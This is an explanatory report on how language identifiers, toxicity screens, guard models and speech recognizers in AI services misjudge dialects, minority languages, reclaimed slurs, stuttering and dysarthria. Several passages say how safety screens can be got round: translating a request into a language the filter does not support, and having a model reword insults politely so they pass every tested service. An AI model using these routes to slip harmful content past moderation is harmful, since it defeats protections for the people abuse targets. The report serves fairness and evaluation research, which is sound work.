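The web test probably misses some errors, because existing identifiers chose most of the text that volunteers saw, and writing that none of them recognized had little chance of being included. It also counts as errors some disputes over labels, such as whether a text is Arabic in general or Egyptian Arabic. In one published example, GlotLID labeled a headline about Uyghur religious freedom as Uyghur, which looks right, but the reference label was Uzbek.

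Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models as language identifiers, using a sample from all their test sets. GPT-5 scored 91.8 to GlotLID's 93.5 on 76 widely supported languages, but 66.6 to GlotLID's 90.6 on African languages. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. GlotLID also had an advantage because it was trained on text similar to some of the test material.

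Unsupported languages and informal writing both lower language identifiers' scores. Ojo and colleagues ran eight identifiers on five kinds of text and reported F1 scores for all languages and for supported languages only, which helps separate the two effects. The results for GlotLID and CLD3 show how supporting many languages affects scores.

| Text | GlotLID, all | GlotLID, supported | CLD3, all | CLD3, supported |
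|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal translations | 93.3 | 95.7 | 33.4 | 95.5 |
| Children's stories | 90.3 | 95.4 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| Sentences for reading aloud | 69.3 | 90.9 | 69.7 | 92.7 |
| Translations into less common languages | 64.6 | 87.1 | 15.9 | 84.1 |
| Tweets | 71.8 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

CLD3 scores 15.9 mostly because it doesn't support enough of the languages in that set. It does well on the 18 it supports. Both identifiers supported the main languages in the tweets, so their low scores there have other causes, such as slang, abbreviations and similar languages. An operator whose users write in Wolof needs an identifier that supports it, but support for more languages would help little with informal Spanish.

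Language identifiers tend to score lower on languages with less digital text, even when they support those languages. On the children's stories, GlotLID averaged 97.2 for four languages with the most resources and 62.5 for 18 with the fewest. The second average comes from only 99 texts.

Much of this research aims to improve the collection of training text. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) notes that two very large text collections, FineWeb and HPLT, rely on identifiers such as GlotLID and OpenLID. Someone building a collection can discard every doubtful line, but a live gate has to do something with each message while the user waits. The gate may also have evidence that the tests leave out, such as the user's browser language and earlier messages. But chat messages are often shorter than the lines in the web test, which averaged 215 characters. Benchmark scores therefore show which languages and styles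 are at risk, but not the error rate of a live gate.

### English that identifiers label as foreign

The closest evidence on live systems is older. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), Blodgett, Green and O'Connor first reported that identifiers performed worse on African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor repeated the test on 20,000 tweets, nearly all in English. They used census data on where people tweeted to find words typical of African American and white neighborhoods, then chose tweets that strongly matched one group or the other. Three of the four identifiers they tested were in commercial use: IBM's and Microsoft's public services, and the one Twitter ran on its own posts.

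The gaps were widest in tweets of five words or fewer. The table gives the percentage of these tweets that each system correctly labeled as English.

| Identifier | African American-aligned | White-aligned | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| langid.py (open source) | 68.0 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 6.6 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 15.1 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 19.7 |

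A service that accepted only what Twitter's identifier labeled as English would have rejected 46 percent of the short tweets in the African American-aligned group and 26 percent in the other group. For tweets of more than ten words, no gap between the groups exceeded five points, and in the longest tweets Twitter's identifier did slightly better on the African American-aligned group. But about 42 percent of all African American-aligned tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer.

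A higher threshold would not have fixed every error. For example, langid.py labeled the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9 percent confidence. Here "den" means "then" and "finna" means "about to". A current language model would probably interpret the tweet correctly, but a service that rejected Danish would filter it out before the model received it.

Jurgens and colleagues found a similar problem across countries. In January 2016 they collected 984,000 tweets containing health-related words from cities in 25 countries with English-speaking populations. Of 1,000 tweets they checked, 99.4 percent were in English. Two popular identifiers, langid.py and CLD2, recognized less of the English from countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

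The researchers then trained an identifier on more varied text. They looked for people with at least 20 tweets, 95 percent of which had the same language label, and assumed that the rest were in that language too. This let them relabel tweets that older identifiers had got wrong and use them as training examples. When they checked 500 tweets whose label had changed, the new label was right in nearly all cases. The new identifier improved recall of English tweets by 23.9 percent for Nigeria and 17.4 percent for India. Much of the gap therefore came from the choice of training text, and developers can reduce the gap by choosing more varied text.

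The commercial services may have changed a great deal since 2017. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters used to select training text, including language filters. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. This suggests that the bias persists in tools for building text collections, but the study didn't measure how often live services reject people's input.

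### What services do with unsupported languages

Current documentation describes how services are meant to handle unsupported languages, but not how often this happens. Some products reject the message. LiteLLM's *Javelin Guardrails* documents a language check that runs before the model and returns "Unable to complete request, language violation detected". Protect AI's *Language Scanner* compares the detected language with the operator's list of allowed languages. If no language scores above the threshold, the message passes. The scanner's model recognizes only about 20 languages, so an English-only service could block a clear message in Turkish but admit one in Hausa that the scanner cannot identify.

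Operators have a good reason to reject languages that their safety filter cannot process, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the filter by translating a harmful request. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that its guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". Serving only supported languages may be cheaper to maintain, but it excludes legitimate users along with attackers.

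Language support can also differ between filters in one product. Amazon's Standard tier supports Hausa, Amharic and romanized Hindi when it checks for topics the operator has banned, but does not list them for its main content filters. The older Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish for both.

Other services apply rules for a different language. When Sightengine cannot determine a message's language, it uses the first language on the customer's list. If a customer lists only English and French, a Chinese message is checked against the rules for whichever comes first. Sightengine does not return the detected language, so the customer cannot easily tell which rules were applied.

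Google's Model Armor screens prompts before they reach a model. Until February 27, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, it skipped this screening if the language it detected in a request differed from the one the application had stated. It now uses the stated language without trying to detect another. This protects people whose dialect confuses the detector, provided the application states the right language. Google has tested Model Armor's main safety filters in nine languages and says that quality may vary in others.

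A language label can also affect people without blocking them. When there is a mismatch, NeuralTrust's *Language Validator* adds an instruction for the model to answer in the operator's chosen language. If detection fails, it lets the request through. The toolkit in NVIDIA's *Content Safety* uses the detected language to choose the wording of a refusal, so a person whose language it misidentifies may get a refusal they cannot read.

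Letting people state their language would prevent many of these errors, and Sightengine recommends it, but the choice has to reach the filter. According to its documentation, Bifrost, software that connects applications to language models, sends text to Model Armor without per-request language settings. On such a service, a person could choose the right language in the app and the filter would not receive it.

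## Toxicity screens

Once a service has settled on a language, the text goes to a toxicity screen, a classifier that estimates how likely a message is to be hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. Technology companies developed many of these classifiers to moderate comments on websites and social media, and later also put them in front of language models. For example, OpenAI's moderation service is also ChatGPT's hate speech filter, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025).

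Platforms automate toxicity screening mainly because of the volume of messages. Perspective API, one of the best-known services, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. The alternative is to have people read the messages. Some outsourced moderators do this for as little as $1.80 an hour, and the work often harms their mental health. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective API, will shut the service down after December 31, 2026. Many platforms are moving to *guard models*, separate classifiers that judge whether a text is unsafe and are often language models themselves.

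### From labeled examples to a block

A developer collects many comments and pays people to label each one, for example as hateful, offensive or neither. Software turns the comments into numbers, and training adjusts a classifier until its outputs come close to the labels. The classifier then gives each new message a score for each category, such as 0.83 for hate and 0.12 for threats. The operator sets the thresholds and decides whether to block a high-scoring message, issue a warning or send the message to a human reviewer. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw discourages full automation because classifiers make mistakes. But chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, which leaves little time for human review.

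A toxicity classifier learns to use any feature that correlates with the labels, even a harmless one. Suppose 1,000 comments in a training set contain the word "gay", and people labeled 600 of them toxic because abusers often use the word. A classifier with no other information would give any comment containing the word a score of 0.60. At a threshold of 0.50, it would block "I'm gay and want advice on telling my parents." If the developer added 2,000 harmless comments containing the word, the toxic share would fall to 600 in 3,000 and the score to 0.20. Real classifiers use the whole sentence, which reduces but does not eliminate the effect of a single word.

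### Identity terms

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one experiment, they changed only the group named in a neutral sentence and compared the scores. In another, they estimated how much each word contributed to a score. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless statements about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and too many replies that challenged hate speech.

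Google's service produced the most extreme result. It labeled 385 of 400 test statements about Jewish people as toxic, although only half were harmful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The next table compares error rates, in percent, on two collections, each half hateful and half harmless. The first consists of long comments, and the hate in it is mostly open. The second focuses on stereotypes and hints, which often contain no slur or insult.

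| Service | Open hate: harmless flagged | Open hate: hateful missed | Implied hate: harmless flagged | Implied hate: hateful missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

Every service missed more of the implied hate. The table shows that a person's chance of a wrongful block can depend heavily on which service the operator bought, though the providers may have updated their models since 2024.

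*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, January 2025) audited toxicity screens from OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai. It compared how often each service flagged comments about majority and minority groups, using public comments that each mentioned one group and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. On all four services, the gap was largest for sexual orientation. OpenAI's was the widest at 13.2 percentage points, compared with its gaps of 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. When comments mentioned both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's gap for ethnicity rose to 10.4 points.

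This measure does not account for whether the comments were toxic, so some of the gap may come from differences in how much abuse each group attracts. Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this with a second measure that covered only comments with a negative view of the group, and OpenAI again had the largest gaps. Google's service appeared to treat the groups almost equally, but it flagged a much larger share of all comments than the others did. The group labels describe whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so the results show that a gay person asking about gay life may face extra blocks, but not how often.

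In the same audit, Achara and Chhabra tested whether wording matters more than meaning by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each comment. The model tended to replace rude words with polite ones. "Are you really that ignorant?" became "Are you truly that uninformed?" and got past all four services. After the rewrite, OpenAI's service flagged only 35 percent of the Reddit comments it had flagged before. The rewriting made some comments milder, but 84 of 100 harmful Reddit comments checked by hand were still harmful. People who can phrase an insult formally are therefore more likely to get past these filters than people who write bluntly.

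### African American English and the people who label it

Some of the bias comes from the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of labeled tweets that many researchers had used to train classifiers. One had about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. In the smaller collection, that likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive."

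The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labeled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in the English associated with white Americans. The second wrongly labeled 26.0 and 4.5 percent of such tweets, respectively, as "abusive." Yet the first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3 percent, against 87.5), probably because most of those tweets already carried the "offensive" label. An operator who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the filter worked better for African Americans.

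Perspective API had similar trouble at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

Sap and colleagues tested whether labelers would judge 1,351 tweets differently with more context. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet got five judgments in each condition. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers who saw only the text said yes 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.1 percent for those who saw the dialect and 30.1 percent for those told to consider race.

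A developer could therefore change the labels just by changing the instructions. But the experiment does not show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers also inferred dialect from vocabulary, so some writers may have had a different background from the one the workers assumed.

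### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use slurs for that group among themselves, as a sign of friendship or pride. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues collected judgments on 300 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or a slur against women for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). The 21 labelers all belonged to the communities concerned and judged whether each use was reclaimed if the author was also a member.

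*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) compared these judgments with the output of four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective API. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, scores across the three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers built it to judge requests to language models, and the test used free-standing posts. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

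The community members' judgments are also an unreliable standard for scoring the systems. On a similar scale, their agreement with one another was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the homophobic slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The systems did worst on the word that people agreed about least, and no system can closely match a majority verdict when the majority is often slim. This disagreement limits what better labels can achieve, but it does not excuse a filter that flags every use. In interviews, labelers attributed their different readings to their own experience with the words.

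The right reading of a post also depends on who wrote it, which the text often does not reveal. Chance and colleagues asked the labelers whether they would report each post, first if its author were a member of the group and then if the author were an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores fit the answers about outsiders better, so in effect it defaulted to the hostile reading.

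### One prompt in six kinds of English

Studies of real tweets compare different messages, so a gap between groups might reflect what people said as well as how they said it. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) kept the content the same. It started with 4,616 image-generation prompts in standard American English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original.

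Three text filters screened all the prompts. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier that blocks any prompt scoring above 0.5. LatentGuard turns a prompt into a list of numbers and blocks the prompt if that list is too similar to the lists for a set of harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation service scores each category of harm separately. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each filter flagged and the percentage of harmful prompts that it missed.

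| English | NSFW-T: flagged | NSFW-T: missed | LatentGuard: flagged | LatentGuard: missed | OpenAI: flagged | OpenAI: missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 47.6 | 0.1 | 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 0.2 | 71.8 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 58.1 | 0.3 | 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 0.2 | 70.2 |
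| Jamaican | 8.0 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 58.3 | 0.2 | 74.6 |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts nearly three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English, and twice as often in African American English. It scored a description of a boy on a skateboard 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. Indian English made no difference, and in Jamaican English NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts and missed fewer harmful ones than in standard English.

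OpenAI's service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect. The share of harmful prompts it missed rose slightly in most dialects, with the largest increases in African American and Jamaican English. Its miss rate of about 70 percent overstates its failures, because more than a third of the prompts labeled harmful involved logos, cartoon characters or political subjects, which a screen for hate and violence would not generally be expected to stop.

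LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English. Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" these prompts, but stopping a harmful prompt is not a false positive. The false positives that would affect legitimate users are in the first LatentGuard column, where the rate for African American and Singaporean English is about double the rate for standard English, though still below 9 percent.

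Any unusual text might confuse a filter, so the researchers also tested typos. They added random spelling errors to each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version, measured by the text encoder of an image model called CLIP, and repeated this five times with different errors. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so random noise cannot explain its increases of 17 and 28 points. Typos alone did produce most of LatentGuard's increase in false positives for African American English and more than half of the extra misses by OpenAI's service in Jamaican English.

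The study's main weakness is that a machine wrote the dialect. Kim and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every prompt back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5 percent of pairs, but no native speaker checked whether the text was natural. The published examples of Chicano English contain "lil," "sittin" and "and stuff," which are common in casual English generally. The typo test does not rule out that NSFW-T reacts to informality rather than to Chicano English. Casual prompts in standard English would have distinguished the two explanations. Real speakers' false positive rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

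In the same study, Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator without safety features, produced images of similar toxicity for standard and dialect prompts, which suggests that the text filters are the main source of the gap. The study also tested add-ons to the generator using harmless prompts. PromptGuard, which attaches learned safety instructions to every prompt, made the image stray from the request for about 20 percent of standard prompts and 40 to 50 percent of dialect prompts, although the measure used cannot distinguish censorship from a poor picture. Another add-on, which steers the image as the model generates it, did so less than 1 percent of the time in every dialect.

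In a smaller test with German and Arabic, OpenAI's service caught 31.9 percent of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1 percent in Bavarian. It caught 2.5 percentage points fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic.

### Guard models in eleven languages

Differences between languages can be far larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models on public test sentences in eleven languages, all written or checked by native speakers. Some sentences expressed hate without a slur or insult, and others were harmless but looked hateful, for instance because they quoted hate to condemn it.

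Two of the authors are co-founders and officers of Tuteliq, a company that sells software for detecting harmful behavior online, and the third advises it, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools fall short. But they did not test Tuteliq's product, and they published their code and the output for every sentence, so others can check the results.

The table shows the two larger guard models in five of the languages, in percent.

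| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 60.7 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 63.5 | 4.3 |
| Polish | 31.1 | 18.6 | 63.9 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 15.9 |
| Romanized Hindi | 19.9 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

These rates are much higher than ordinary messages would produce, because the harmless sentences were designed to be confusing. Developers also built the guard models to judge requests under a broad safety policy rather than to detect hate speech specifically. The comparison between languages is more informative than the rates themselves.

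PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed far more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Arabic speakers would therefore be wrongly blocked more often and protected less. Both models missed the most hate in romanized Hindi but also flagged the fewest harmless sentences, so an audit that reported only false positives would rank Hindi speakers as the best treated.

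Sabadin and colleagues also measured the chance that a system scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one, which does not depend on a threshold. Guessing would give 0.5. They compared the results with how well individual native speakers had sorted the same sentences. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labeled 55 percent of the harmless sentences hateful.

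Going from the small version of Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter one improved the average across nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and romanized Hindi stayed at 0.54. The gaps in missed hate between the best and worst of the eleven languages were much larger than chance alone would produce.

### Whether both errors have one cause

Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful flags and missed harm both happen because systems judge a message by its words and not by what it does. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats," which is sinister if an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless if an older brother sends it about a surprise present. No word in it is abusive, so a filter that relies on vocabulary would give both messages the same low score.

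Some of the evidence suggests that toxicity screens respond to words associated with harm. The keyword list caught hate without slurs mainly by matching words for groups, such as "gay" and "black," and the same words caused its false positives. In an earlier study, four classifiers correctly labeled only 18 to 40 percent of harmless reclaimed slurs but almost all harmless swearing. Training data contain plenty of friendly swearing and few friendly slurs, so the classifiers had learned which words usually accompany harm. The rewritten Reddit comments also support this explanation, since changing the wording was enough to get them past the screen.

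But the eleven-language test cannot show whether the errors come from a reliance on vocabulary. A lack of suitable training text explains the results for Arabic and romanized Hindi at least as well, since a system that understands little Arabic will confuse hateful and harmless Arabic sentences even if it judges meaning well in English. Labels are another source of error. If workers mark friendly tweets as offensive, as in the study by Sap and colleagues, even a classifier that understands the tweets will learn to repeat the mistake.

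The two errors, flagging harmless text and missing harmful text, also don't always affect the same people. The keyword list flagged 52.7 percent of harmless English sentences and missed 60.7 percent of the hate, while in Arabic it flagged only 4.3 percent of harmless sentences but missed all the hate. Apart from Hindi, PolyGuard made both errors most often in the languages it handled worst. In the dialect study, NSFW-T flagged more harmless Chicano English without missing more harm, while OpenAI's service missed more harm without flagging more harmless text.

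The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that any filter that is bad at separating harmful from harmless text in some dialect or language must often either block harmless text or admit harmful text, depending on its threshold. But misleading words, scarce training text, biased labels and missing context can each cause this problem, and they need different remedies. The authors also suggest that filters built to recognize behavior would treat languages more evenly, but they acknowledge that this is untested and say that the necessary test sets do not yet exist.

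### Moving the threshold

A classifier in effect ranks messages from least to most suspicious, and the threshold divides that ranking at one point. Moving the threshold does not change the ranking, so it only trades one kind of error for the other.

The small Qwen3Guard model has a label, "Controversial," between safe and unsafe. When Sabadin and colleagues also counted it as a flag, the share of harmless sentences flagged in ten of the languages rose from between 40 and 50 percent to between 78 and 85 percent. Changing a written policy can have a similar effect to moving a threshold. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the instructions of Google's ShieldGemma stating that reclaimed slurs are not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for abusive ones. The model agreed with the community labels more often, but the risk of missing real abuse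 increased.

Changing the threshold can still help when a filter ranks statements well but its threshold is poorly set. On one collection of implied hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless statements but missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones, even though it ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one 83 percent of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more hate but also flagged more harmless statements. But a change that helps one service can harm another. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the gaps between groups narrowed for Perspective and widened for Google.

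The operator could also set a different threshold for each dialect. NSFW-T's rates of wrongful blocks and missed harm add up to 44 percentage points in both standard and African American English. The filter seems to separate harmful from harmless text about equally well in both but to score African American English higher overall, so a higher threshold for that dialect might bring its error rates close to the standard ones. For Chicano English the sum is about 68 points, which suggests that the filter has trouble telling harmful from harmless text and that a new threshold would mostly replace wrongful blocks with missed harm.

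Separate thresholds would also require the service to recognize the dialect of each message, and language identifiers already mistake short messages in African American English for foreign languages. Anyone could get the more lenient treatment by imitating the dialect or asking a language model to do so.

The best threshold also depends on where the filter is used. A toxic message that gets past a public forum's filter reaches the people it attacks, while one that gets past a chatbot's filter usually reaches only the core model, which may still refuse. A miss often does less harm with a chatbot, but a false positive leaves the user without an answer. An operator who copies a strict threshold from a comment section may block too much, although a strict threshold can still make sense if the chatbot's output goes straight to other people.

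### Balanced training data

Better training data can reduce both errors at once because it can change how the filter ranks prompts as well as where the cutoff falls. Kim and colleagues tested this with DistilBERT, the small language model behind NSFW-T. They trained it repeatedly, using about 4,150 prompts each time and varying only the share in each kind of English. They kept all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not do well by memorizing content.

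With standard English alone, the filter's accuracy averaged 95 percent but was only 68 percent for the worst-served group. On average, its false positive rate for a dialect differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points. With equal shares of all six kinds of English, accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 99.95 percent and the gap in false positives disappeared. The filter missed no more harmful prompts than before, so the gain did not come from loosening it.

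Equal shares were unnecessary. When 1 percent of the training prompts were in dialect, about 42 prompts across five dialects, the gap was only 0.1 points. At half a percent it was 5.2 points. Showing the model each group equally often during training, by repeating the few dialect prompts, narrowed that gap to 3.0 points. A more complex method that concentrates on the group with the worst results added almost nothing. Results at half a percent varied widely between runs, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

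Real filters will probably need more than 42 examples. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, so the two are more alike than the writing of any two real speakers. The classes were also easy to tell apart because the harmless prompts were all expanded photo captions. Many included phrases such as "35mm lens," and a model could learn to treat camera terms as a sign of safety. The model may have done something similar, since its accuracy was close to 100 percent. The experiment shows that the architecture did not cause the gap and that a small amount of dialect text can help a lot, but it does not show that the same method would work on chat messages.

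Kim and colleagues consider fully balanced collections impractical for dialects with little written text. Their results suggest that a smaller collection could help, such as a few hundred harmless and harmful messages written by speakers of each dialect, with some held back for testing. More examples would help less with reclaimed slurs, because the same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote it.

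## Speech recognizers

Language identifiers and toxicity screens usually work on text. When a person speaks to a service, a speech recognizer must first produce that text, and its mistakes carry over to every later stage. For some people with motor impairments, voice control is the only practical way to use a computer, as Alsayegh and Masood point out in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025). But conditions such as cerebral palsy can affect both the hands and the speech muscles, so the people who most need a recognizer may get the worst results from it.

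### From the wake word to the transcript

A smart speaker runs a small detector that listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and activates the rest of the system when the detector's score passes a threshold. If the detector misses someone's pronunciation, the system produces no transcript, so measures of transcription accuracy leave these failures out. A lower threshold would accept more pronunciations but also activate the system during unrelated conversations. Apps with a microphone button skip this step.

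The system then has to detect when the person starts and stops speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed period of silence. A short wait cuts people off, and a long one delays every reply. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured this trade-off on recordings of Turkish speech. Half of the mid-turn pauses lasted 0.5 seconds or less, but a system had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt at most one pause in ten. CareConnect, the hospital booking assistant, waits 1.5 seconds, so it would probably still interrupt a few of these speakers.

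A detector can also check whether the words so far seem to form a complete sentence. In the Turkish test, a language model trained for this shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second at the same interruption rate. The choice of detector can matter more. *TurnBench* (2026) found that detectors using sound alone responded too readily, while most of those that also used language stayed within the benchmark's limit on false positives. Two OpenAI configurations it tested differed only in how they detected the end of a turn, yet had very different false positive rates.

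People who stutter sometimes have blocks, moments when they know the next word but cannot say it. A detector tuned to fluent speakers may treat the silence as the end of the turn and send half a sentence to the core model, and the system may then start talking over the person. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on 100 recordings that contained pauses, filler words, false starts and corrections. Each task required the system to use software tools, such as flight search.

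| System | Replies that interrupted the person | No reply | Tasks completed when the person paused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-Realtime | 13.5% | 4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 14.1% | 8% | 44.4% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 19.2% | 22% | 50.0% |
| Grok | 25.5% | 6% | 33.3% |
| Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthetic voice | 33.0% | 0% | 44.4% |
| Ultravox | 47.9% | 4% | 33.3% |

Ultravox interrupted so often partly because it tended to say something like "Let me check on that" before the person had finished. The paper doesn't describe any of its 12 speakers as having a stutter, and people with long blocks could be interrupted more often. With a button to hold down while speaking, the system wouldn't have to guess when a person had finished, though not everyone can press one. Letting each person set how long the system waits would help the others without slowing replies for everyone.

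A speech recognizer then transcribes the audio. Some recognizers match each short slice of sound to letters and make little use of the surrounding words. Others, including Whisper, choose each word using both the sound and the words already transcribed. This context helps them identify unclear words, but they can also replace an unusual phrase with a more common one or keep producing text when nobody is speaking.

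Finally, the core model receives the text, usually as a single transcript that does not show the speaker's tone or mark the words the recognizer was least sure about. If the system chose the wrong language, the transcript may be nonsense.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recognizer's accuracy is the *word error rate*, which compares the transcript with a correct version written by a person:

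word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is the number of words the recognizer substituted, deleted, or inserted, divided by the number of words the person said. Suppose a patient says "Don't cancel my Thursday refill" and the recognizer returns "Cancel my Thursday refill." It has deleted one word of five, so the error rate is 20 percent, and the request now means the opposite. If the patient says "Um, cancel my Thursday refill" and the recognizer drops "um," the rate is also 20 percent, but the meaning stays the same.

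The word error rate can exceed 100 percent if the recognizer inserts many words. It also counts harmless differences, such as "20" for "twenty," as errors unless the tester first converts both transcripts to the same format.

A recognizer's average error rate can hide problems with short answers, such as "no", which may matter more than long ones in a medical conversation. *Decoding disparities* tested recognizers on conversations between nurses and patients at home. Amazon's general recognizer had a word error rate of 86 percent on utterances of fewer than five words and 37 percent on those of more than 11. The main cause was that the software assigned words to the wrong speaker.

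The score also depends on what the tester counts as correct. For stuttered speech, the reference transcript can be verbatim, with every repetition, or contain only what the person meant to say. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognizers against both versions of 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. One NVIDIA model ranked first on the verbatim version, with a word error rate of 17.2 percent, but fifth on the intended version, with 27.4 percent. Another NVIDIA model, Canary, had the lowest rate on the intended version, at 13.9 percent.

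Although a speech therapist may need the repetitions, a voice assistant needs the intended message, so an operator who chose the assistant's recognizer by its verbatim score could get about twice as many errors as necessary.

### Stuttering and dysarthria

In the same test, the recognizers handled prolonged sounds best and repeated fragments and phrases worst. They often turned a repetition into a different word. One person said "you're you're you're a bully," which Canary transcribed as "you're bullied" and Whisper as "your your bullet." Another was trying to say "I had therapy," which Canary transcribed as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." The core model would be unlikely to recover "therapy" from that transcript.

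Toyin and colleagues tested freely available speech recognizers, at their default settings, on stuttered speech. Whisper's word error rate for the intended message was 16.1 percent, and the two weakest recognizers had rates above 72 percent. The study did not include fluent speakers, so its results don't measure the gap between people who stutter and everyone else.

Dysarthria is a weakness or lack of coordination in the speech muscles, which can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. It affects an estimated 170 people in 100,000. Alsayegh and Masood sent 732 recordings from eight people with dysarthria to eight commercial services in September 2025. The table gives the word error rates. Current recognizers usually have a word error rate below 5 percent on typical speech.

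| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1 | 23.8 | 63.9 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

Most of the services worked well for the two people with mild dysarthria, but none was usable for the four with severe dysarthria. The medical version of Deepgram's recognizer was no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because its training focused on medical vocabulary rather than unusual pronunciation.

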